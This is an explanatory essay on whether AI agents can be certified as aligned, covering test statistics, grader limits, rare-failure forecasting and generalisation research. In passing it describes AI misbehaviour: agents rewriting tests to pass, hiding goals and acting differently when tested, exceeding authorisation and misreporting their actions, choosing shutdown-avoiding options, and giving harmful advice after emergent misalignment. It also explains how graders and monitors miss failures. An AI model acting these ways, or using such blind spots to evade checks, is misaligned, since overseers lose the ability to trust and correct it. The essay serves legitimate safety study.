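# Can an AI agent be certified as aligned?

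## What would it mean to certify an AI agent as aligned?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people intend. In 1960, before the term was in use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with "had better be quite sure" it is the purpose they want. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) treat his remark as an early version of the problem.

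Companies that deploy AI agents now face this question in practice. An agent is a model together with its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and the software that runs it. It can edit files, run programs or send messages without a person checking each step. Customers, regulators, investors and insurers would all like some way of knowing that an agent will behave. For many consumer products, a buyer can ask to see a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders scrutinise AI systems less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

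A certificate of alignment would be a statement by a named issuer that a specified agent meets a specified standard of alignment, within a stated scope and period. Alignment here means an agent's tendency to act as its developers or users intend, or as a stated standard requires, including in situations where nobody has observed it. That last condition causes most of the difficulty, because an issuer can examine only the agent's past behavior and how its developer built it, while the people who rely on the certificate care about what the agent will do next.

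### The parts of a certificate

Certifiers of ordinary goods already have a vocabulary for this. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines the "object" as whatever the requirements apply to, which can be a product, process, system, organisation, or a combination of these. A requirement is a stated need or expectation. The issuer's statement that the object meets the requirements has a scope, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. The statement is not a legal guarantee by itself.

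Suppose a company wants a coding agent to maintain its software, with access to its files. The agent's certificate might read as follows.

| Part | What the issuer has to state | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which thing the statement covers | One version of the model, with its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and the software that runs it |
| Standard | The requirements | The agent does the task an engineer sets, changes nothing outside the folders that the task names, sends no company data out, leaves security checks on, and reports truthfully what it did |
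| Scope | The uses and situations | Maintenance of three internal programs, with an engineer approving each change before release |
| Evidence | What the issuer examined | Records of 1,000 test tasks, with no breach of the standard in any of them |
| Issuer | Who vouches for it | A testing firm with no stake in the developer or the customer |
| Period of validity | When the statement lapses | After six months, or at the first material change |

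The 1,000 tasks are a behavioural test, a finite procedure that judges an agent only by how it responds to inputs. The tested domain is the set of situations from which the testers drew those tasks. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an agent's training or testing and those it meets in use. Black-box evidence comes only from inputs and outputs. White-box evidence also uses the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its internal activity or its training record. A material change is a change to the agent or its surroundings large enough to warrant a new assessment, such as a new model version or access to the payroll system.

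Testing, verification, audit, certification and assurance are easy to mix up. ISO/IEC defines the first four. Applied to an AI agent, testing determines one or more of its characteristics by a set procedure, such as counting the tasks in which it broke a rule. Verification uses objective evidence to confirm that a claim about meeting the requirements is true. An audit is a wider process of gathering information about the agent and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. In certification, a third party with no interest as supplier or user issues a statement that the agent has met the requirements. Assurance, in ordinary usage, is the justified confidence that this work gives people who rely on the agent.

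On these definitions, a developer who vouches for its own agent is making a declaration, however good its evidence. Only an outsider can certify.

Computer scientists use "verification" more strictly, to mean a proof that a program meets a formal specification in every case. A procedure for verifying alignment is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. Achieving only one of these is easy, since a procedure that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete.

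Where proof isn't possible, a developer can offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Continuing assurance means repeatedly gathering evidence after approval, with rules for narrowing, suspending or withdrawing that approval.

### A claim about what the agent would do

Alignment looks like what philosophers call a disposition, a property that something can have without ever displaying it. A glass can be fragile, for example, and never break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe compassion and care in an AI system as a "standing disposition", a set of truths about what an agent would do across varied circumstances. A certificate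 of alignment therefore covers what a coding agent would do if it found a payroll password in a file, even if nobody has ever left one where the agent could read it.

Claims about capability need different evidence from claims about alignment. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. If the coding agent repairs a certain kind of bug once, without luck or leaked answers, it can repair that kind of bug. A thousand failures would not show that it can't, since better instructions might let it succeed. For alignment, one well-behaved afternoon shows very little, while a single deliberate leak of the payroll file would count heavily against the certificate.

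The contrast also appears in the mathematics of measurement. In the usual statistical model of ability, which comes from educational testing, the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies need a second curve that falls as the first one rises:

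P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band in which it leads to success, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average and the last one $5, so a chooser who is too reckless or too timid will pick a worse option. The coding agent could likewise fail by deleting files too freely or by asking permission too often.

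Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other of four tendencies. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and the predictions improved when they combined tendencies with capabilities. So a finite number of answers can support a forecast about new cases. But the tendencies were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to make claims about things one doesn't know, and the questions were deliberately easy, with three options each. These conditions are very different from those of an agent that has file access and an opportunity to misuse it.

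David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) rejects defining a disposition with a plain "if", as in "a fragile glass is one that would break if somebody struck it", and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of counterexample. In Martin's, a device senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead at that moment, so anyone who checks by touching finds it dead. In the second, packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. In the third, a listener hates the noise a sturdy styrofoam dish makes when struck so much that he tears the dish apart.

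All three have rough counterparts in an agent. Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to detect signs that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on them. An agent that did act on them could resemble the wire. An approval rule that stops every bad change before release resembles the packing, since it prevents the damage but leaves the agent's tendency unchanged. A faulty disk can garble a good edit, and the resulting harm to the company is no evidence about the agent's dispositions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the last point more generally, arguing that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none, so harmful outcomes alone cannot establish misalignment.

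### Which object, and whose standard?

Philosophers disagree about whether a glass in protective packing is still disposed to break when struck. Some say it isn't, while others say the packing changes nothing because a thing's dispositions depend only on its own make-up. Whoever writes the first line of an alignment certificate has to settle a similar question.

The narrowest thing an issuer could certify is the set of weights. That certificate would have to hold for every agent anyone might build on them, under any instructions and with any tools, which is far more than an issuer could examine. Certifying the model with its instructions is closer to what the company uses, but it leaves out the permissions that determine whether the agent can reach the payroll file. The third option is to certify the whole agent. This seems the only sensible choice for the coding agent, because most of the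 standard concerns files, checks and data that exist only in the full system. However, the certificate then attributes to the agent restraint that may come from the approval rule, and it doesn't cover the same model without that rule.

Drawing the boundary too tightly can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from judging the whole by one part, such as a component in isolation. They would draw the boundary wider still, around the company, since risk also depends on its hardware and how it makes decisions.

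People also disagree about the standard. Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to make a failing test pass. An issuer who defines alignment as doing the assigned task could accept an agent that rewrites the test so that it passes, because that satisfies the words of the request. One who defines it as following the developer's intent would want the agent to fix the bug, which is presumably what the engineer meant and what the developer built the agent to do. One who demands good values might insist that the agent object if it finds that the code hides a fee from customers.

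Like these imaginary issuers, researchers disagree about what "aligned" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask what is being aligned, and to what, whenever the word is used, and find three ideals in the technical literature. Under "task reliability", a system's measurable behaviour should match its developers' intentions. "Social judiciousness" applies an outside moral standard to systems as people actually use them, so a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what goals very capable future systems would optimise for, and whether they would hide those goals until humans could no longer interfere.

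The three can conflict. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object because it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. These readers would therefore interpret an unqualified "aligned" on a certificate differently, and some would be wrong about what the issuer had checked.

Großmann also objects that intentions are not directly observable, and that if nobody fixes them before the agent acts, almost any bad result can later be called "unintended". He wants the target set in advance, as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time. But he doubts that "human values" can serve as a target, since people disagree about values, change them, and may change them because of AI. He also cites proofs that no general procedure can certify alignment over an open-ended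 range of situations. Still, he grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The coding agent's standard is narrow in this way, so it could plausibly be certified, but it is a poor match for what most people take "aligned" to mean.

### Disposition or distribution?

People who agree on what is being certified and by what standard still disagree about what kind of fact a certificate establishes. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that the answers a system gives in a sample of situations "do not uniquely identify" the disposition behind them. The same obedient answer can come from a stable grasp of the relevant value, a habit tied to situations that look like tests, a circuit that triggers refusals, a shortcut to reward, or a strategy of deception. Aristotle similarly distinguished the virtuous person from the merely self-controlled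 one, who acts the same way despite wanting to do otherwise.

As a remedy, Zare proposes temporarily disturbing the system's internal states and seeing whether it returns to appropriate behaviour. She would compare it with a second system that did equally well on the tests for different reasons. She adds that returning is not enough, because a vicious disposition can be just as stable as a good one.

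Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, takes nearly the opposite view. He treats alignment as a property of external behaviour, namely the distribution of actions and outcomes that a decision rule produces under uncertainty. An evaluator builds a scenario generator, runs the agent through a sample of scenarios and estimates the violation rate as the share of runs that break a constraint. The agent is admissible if this rate and the average loss in the worst share of runs both stay under limits the institution has chosen. If the coding agent had broken a rule in 4 of its 1,000 tasks, its estimated violation rate would be 0.4 per cent, and it would meet the first condition at a company with a 1 per cent limit. Duffey also writes that alignment cannot be "certified once".

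This gives an issuer something to measure, and the two views are closer than they look. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define a disposition in terms of proportions: a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which somebody strikes it. On that account, a careful agent could slip occasionally and still be careful, much as a fragile glass can survive a knock. The standing objection is that nobody has a good way to weigh the cases, which are infinitely many and differ in how close they are to real life. Duffey's evaluator faces the same problem when building the scenario generator, because the measured rate holds only for the scenarios the generator produces.

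Researchers still disagree about whether two agents with identical figures can differ in alignment. Suppose two coding agents both leave the payroll file alone in all 1,000 tasks, one because the task gave it no reason to touch the file, the other because it had learned to avoid the name of the testers' folder. For Zare, they already differ in alignment. On Duffey's measure, they score the same until the scenarios include a payroll file in a folder with an unfamiliar name, which testers have to think of adding.

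## How much does a long run of passed tests show?

According to its certificate, the coding agent did not breach the standard in any of 1,000 test tasks. Even if we generously assume that the company's real tasks resemble the test tasks and that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, this result alone supports a weaker claim than most people would expect.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

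Let p be the probability that the agent breaks a rule on a randomly chosen task, and suppose that the outcome of one task has no bearing on any other. The agent then passes one task with probability 1 − p, and n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

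Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3 per cent. An agent with that failure rate would break a rule about 3,000 times in a million tasks, but would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 1,000 runs. To show a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million clean runs. An issuer who wants to reduce the one-in-twenty chance to one in a hundred has to replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound to about 4.6/n.

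This is an upper bound on the true rate, which could be far lower, or zero, and nobody could tell from the clean runs. The same reasoning applies when there are a few failures. After 4 breaches in 1,000 tasks, true rates up to about 0.9 per cent remain plausible, so the agent would only narrowly meet a company's 1 per cent limit.

Whether 0.3 per cent is tolerable depends on the harm and the number of tasks. A company might accept that rate for incomplete reports but not for payroll leaks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that, at a million queries a day, even a failure rate of one in a million means about one harmful output daily.

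### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to test software that lives depend on. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so it runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

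AI developers have an easier time because they can run many copies of an agent at once. If each task takes an hour, one copy would need about 340 years to finish three million tasks, but 10,000 copies could finish them in under two weeks. Someone would then have to judge three million records of what the agent did.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free period says about the future. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer who starts with no opinion about it, in a particular mathematical sense. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

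t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If we count tasks instead of hours, the coding agent has about a 91 per cent chance of completing its next 100 tasks without a failure, a 50 per cent chance for the next 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance for the next 9,000. For this observer, the probability that the true rate exceeds 3/n is also about 5 per cent, so the two ways of reasoning give about the same result.

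Passing a long run of tests will make a confident observer more confident, but the initial confidence has to come from something other than those tests. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but is willing to test for only a thousand. That person must essentially believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

The developer's record is one possible source of such confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five well-behaved models in a row would give 6/7, or about 86 per cent. This assumes that the sixth model is the same kind of product as the first five, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two software products are.

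Fixing failures as they appear improves reliability less and less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs a long failure-free run of its own. This risk is probably greater for AI models, because retraining can change weights throughout a model, while a software repair may change only a few lines.

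### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Testers can learn more from each test than whether the model passed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the dangerous answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the elicitation probabilities of the tested prompts to estimate the highest one in a much larger deployment.

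Their method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other maxima. It starts with a set of test prompts and an estimate of the elicitation probability p of each. The forecaster converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. Next, the forecaster takes the ten highest scores and works out what fraction S of prompts score above each of them. For many kinds of distribution, log S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises in this upper range:

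log S = aψ + b.

After fitting a and b to the ten points, the forecaster extends the line. The worst of N deployment prompts should score about as high as the level that one prompt in N exceeds, so setting S = 1/N gives

ψ = −(log N + b)/a,

and reversing the conversion turns this score back into a probability.

The risk can grow quickly with the number of prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst prompt reaches one in 10,000. The model could still pass the test without giving a bad answer. As powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it would shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have an elicitation probability of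 about 1 in 460, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34 per cent of the forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

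They also ran a test closer to alignment. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that cast Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in various fields, then gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools, as they acknowledge.

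The forecasts depend on the line staying straight beyond the tested range and on the test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so chance can change its slope. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones involve billions of queries.

Later work has shown that these conditions matter in practice. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, 250 test prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set only about eight times as big. They explain that this can happen even when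 both sets come from the same distribution, because a type of prompt may be common enough to turn up in deployment but too rare to turn up in the test, and then the line describes only the other prompts.

No forecaster can predict such prompts from the common ones alone, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. The method is promising for certification because a developer could use it to build a model whose worst failures are easier to predict. But its success with passwords doesn't show that anyone can define a suitable risk score for behavior such as deceiving an engineer.

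Another difficulty is that measuring elicitation probabilities can take many samples. Angell and colleagues steer a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and correct for the steering. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give than the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

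They also showed that testing each prompt once can miss harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Innocent rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

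Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of their reworded prompts to forecast the worst of the remaining 70 per cent, and the forecasts were reliable. However, they split the prompts at random, with 25 rewordings of each question, so nearly every question would have had versions in both groups. The result is therefore weaker evidence about entirely new questions.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare behaviour occurs without extrapolating or needing access to the weights. Their procedure starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, searches nearby for prompts with responses at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including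 GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long responses. But they draw their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. An issuer could use these results to compare two agents, but not to state a failure rate on a certificate.

### What breaks the bounds

The 3/n bound treats every test as an independent trial and every verdict as correct. Real test suites often violate both conditions.

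Suppose the testers wrote 50 tasks for the coding agent and made 20 variants of each. If all the variants of a task pass or fail together, the testers have effectively run only 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.3 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the outcomes are only partly correlated, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per task and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tasks count as about 95 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3 per cent. Rewording can change a model's behaviour a lot, so variants do add some information, but a certificate that reports only "1,000 tasks" doesn't show how much.

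Dependence also arises when a developer repairs the agent after each failure and reruns the same tasks until all of them pass. The final clean run shows that the developer fixed the known failures, but it gives much less information about undiscovered ones. Only fresh tasks can provide that information.

Then there are the graders. Nobody is likely to read three million records by hand, so testers use another language model to judge them. If the grader catches a fraction s of real failures, a run with no failures flagged implies only that

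p ≈ 3/(s n).

A grader that catches half of the failures therefore doubles the bound, to 0.6 per cent for 1,000 runs. If it always misses one kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and no number of runs will help. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes the grader. A grader can also count a harmless answer as a failure. In some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues counted an answer about chlorine gas as useful if it contained the word "bleach", so a refusal that warned against mixing bleach with other cleaners could have counted.

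Testers can check a grader by planting failures for it to find. If it catches all 100 of them, the rule of 3/n applies to the grader too, so it may still miss up to about 3 per cent of failures. That limit holds only if real failures resemble the planted ones.

Adding more graders works well only if they make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli studied the same idea in aircraft software, where three separately written programs vote on each output. In their example, each program runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that two programs fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. To rule out the higher figures by experiment, engineers would have to measure joint failures at the same tiny rates they already couldn't measure. Littlewood and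 Strigini explain that even separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program is a sign that another will probably fail too. Graders that are similar language models seem likely to share even more blind spots.

Developers often use stand-ins for human judgement earlier in the process too, such as a learned model of what people would approve of. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* analyses methods that attach a statistical guarantee to an agent's behaviour, and identifies inferred feedback and learned evaluators as a source of hidden dependence. A system can then appear certified while violating the constraint named on its certificate. For example, if the coding agent's developer trains it to satisfy a grader and the testing firm uses the same grader, training will have removed the mistakes that the grader detects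 and left the ones it misses, so the test results will look excellent. The paper also derives conditions under which a valid guarantee is possible, but an issuer would have to show that those conditions hold.

### One failure against many passes

When the claimed failure rate is low, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a developer claims that its agent leaks data no more than once in a million tasks, and a sceptic thinks the rate is one in 10,000. The chance of 1,000 clean runs is 99.9 per cent if the developer is right and 90 per cent if the sceptic is right, so a clean test hardly favours either of them. But a leak somewhere in the 1,000 runs would be about 95 times likelier if the sceptic is right, with a probability of 9.5 per cent rather than about 0.1 per cent.

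A single genuine leak disproves the claim that an agent never leaks data, but no finite number of passed tests can prove it. This difference is smaller for more modest claims. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3 to about 0.47 per cent, which is still compatible with a promise of less than 1 per cent. Before counting a failure, testers also have to check that the agent caused it, and not a grading error or a faulty disk.

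In September 2026, OpenAI acted on evidence of failure and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with less human help. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Jain's published remarks did not identify.

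This judgement was based on rates, not on a single slip. The model had improved in another way, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how hard it is to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. The failures OpenAI had already seen were enough for it to decide against release without knowing how often the model would exceed its permissions in real use.

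A decision to release a model needs more evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Even if the new model scored perfectly on the evaluations its predecessor had failed, the 3/n bound would still apply, with n counting only the new model's tests.

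## Do test results hold in situations nobody tested?

The 3/n bound applies to new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the tests. A certificate of alignment has to cover other tasks too, because the company will eventually give the coding agent a job unlike anything in the tested domain. According to one philosophical argument, no record of past behaviour can establish what the agent will do on such a job. How much this should worry an issuer depends on how training shapes a model and on how well tests have predicted behaviour in real use, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

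### One record, many rules

Testers have observed the agent in a finite number of situations. The argument's other premises are that more than one rule would have produced exactly the behaviour they saw, and that some of those rules require different behaviour in a situation they haven't observed. It follows that the test record alone doesn't show which rule the agent follows, or what it will do in the new situation.

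For example, the coding agent might follow the rule "leave the payroll file alone" or the rule "leave the payroll file alone unless the task can't be finished without it". If all 1,000 test tasks could be finished without the file, the agent would leave it alone in every test under either rule.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and has been examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not been examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Goodman thought people are entitled to project "green" into the future because they have long used it in successful predictions. He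 took the real problem to be saying which regularities people are entitled to extend to new cases.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) applies a similar argument to AI in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American. He compares a system that tells humans the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lies. All the data from before that date fit both systems. The date has passed, which rules out that particular system but not one with a later date.

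Arvan adds that a language model could learn a practically infinite number of rules, and that testers can't safely create the situation that matters most, in which a system has real power over people. A system with misaligned goals would also do best to hide them. He concludes that safety testing can at best create an "illusion" that developers have solved the problem. He thinks examining the model's internal workings fails too, because that evidence is also finite.

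*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a milder conclusion from similar premises. It concludes that tests can reveal particular failures and bound how often an agent breaks the rules under the conditions tested, but don't measure its behaviour under other conditions.

### Are all the rules equally likely?

To get from "many rules fit" to "testing gives only an illusion", Arvan must also assume that nobody has good reason to think some of the fitting rules are more likely than others. A small calculation shows how much his conclusion depends on this assumption.

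Suppose an agent can meet 30 situations and either keeps or breaks its standard in each. There are 2³⁰ possible patterns of behaviour, about a billion. If tests show that the agent keeps the standard in the first ten situations, 2²⁰ patterns remain, about a million, and in exactly half of these it breaks the standard in the eleventh. If all the patterns are equally likely, the chance of a breach in the eleventh situation is therefore one half, the same as before any testing, and it would still be one half for the thirtieth situation after the agent had passed tests in the other 29.

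If the patterns aren't equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the odds between two rules A and B after the tests:

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(record | A) / P(record | B)].

When both rules guarantee a clean record, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An issuer who initially thinks the good rule is 99 times likelier than the bad one will still think so after a million clean tests. Testing eliminates the rules that would have failed, but the odds among the remaining rules have to come from something other than testing. Littlewood and Strigini found much the same for confidence in very reliable software.

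Training must favour some of the rules that fit the data over others. If it picked among them at random, a language model would do no better than chance on questions it hadn't met in training, and models do far better than that. A grue-like rule, such as one with a special exception for one date, also needs something to produce the exception, and ordinary training data contain nothing that would. Most grue-like rules are therefore too unlikely to worry about.

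But some exceptions aren't arbitrary. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, so training might well produce an exception like "unless the task can't be finished without it". Arvan's point about hidden goals is also more than a grue-like puzzle, because a system that had such goals and recognised tests would have a reason to behave well until it could safely stop.

He proposes that society can get adequate behaviour from AI systems only the way it does from people, through policing, deterrence and social practices. But deterrence requires predicting how a system will respond to threats and incentives, and those predictions can only come from a finite record of its past responses. If underdetermination makes testing worthless, it seems to make deterrence worthless too.

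### A wrong rule that passed

In a 2022 experiment, agents learned the wrong rule in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained them to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

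Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the goal its developers intended doesn't. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour in every training level, and adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't have distinguished them. Both rules are simple, so a general preference for simple rules wouldn't have helped either.

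The experiment also shows a limit to the sceptical argument. A single level with the coin in the middle could reveal which rule the agent had learned, and the failure became rarer when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. Testers can therefore tell two rules apart if they think of both. But unlike with a small video game, nobody can list all the features that happened to go together in a coding agent's training.

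### When training on one task changes behaviour everywhere

CoinRun agents were small systems that learned a single game. Researchers have since found that a narrow change in a large language model's training can affect its behavior far beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o using only examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

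This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice, by rewarding cheating on harmless tasks, and even by training on data in which each example looks innocent, such as statements of aesthetic preference. An issuer who tests only the domain that a developer has just changed could miss the effect, just as coding tests alone would not have revealed the answers about electrocution.

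However, it also suggests that a model's habits are connected, since training on insecure code changed the model's advice about money and health. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" already present in the model, which then shows up in many kinds of answer. Other proposed causes are the intentions that the training data imply and the training process itself, and researchers haven't settled the matter. If bad habits do tend to occur together, a test in one domain provides some evidence about behaviour in untested ones.

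Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They compared each model with its version before fine-tuning and left out test items from the domain it was fine-tuned on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not the prompts or further training in itself.

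Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. An issuer may therefore learn from a single score that something is wrong with a model, but not what to expect from it. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, though, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also cite work in which models passed the standard evaluations after attempted repairs but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

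*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 language models as their developers had released them. The 904 scenarios covered 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy and accepting correction, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. A single factor accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation in scores, and Petrova and Burden compare this factor to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

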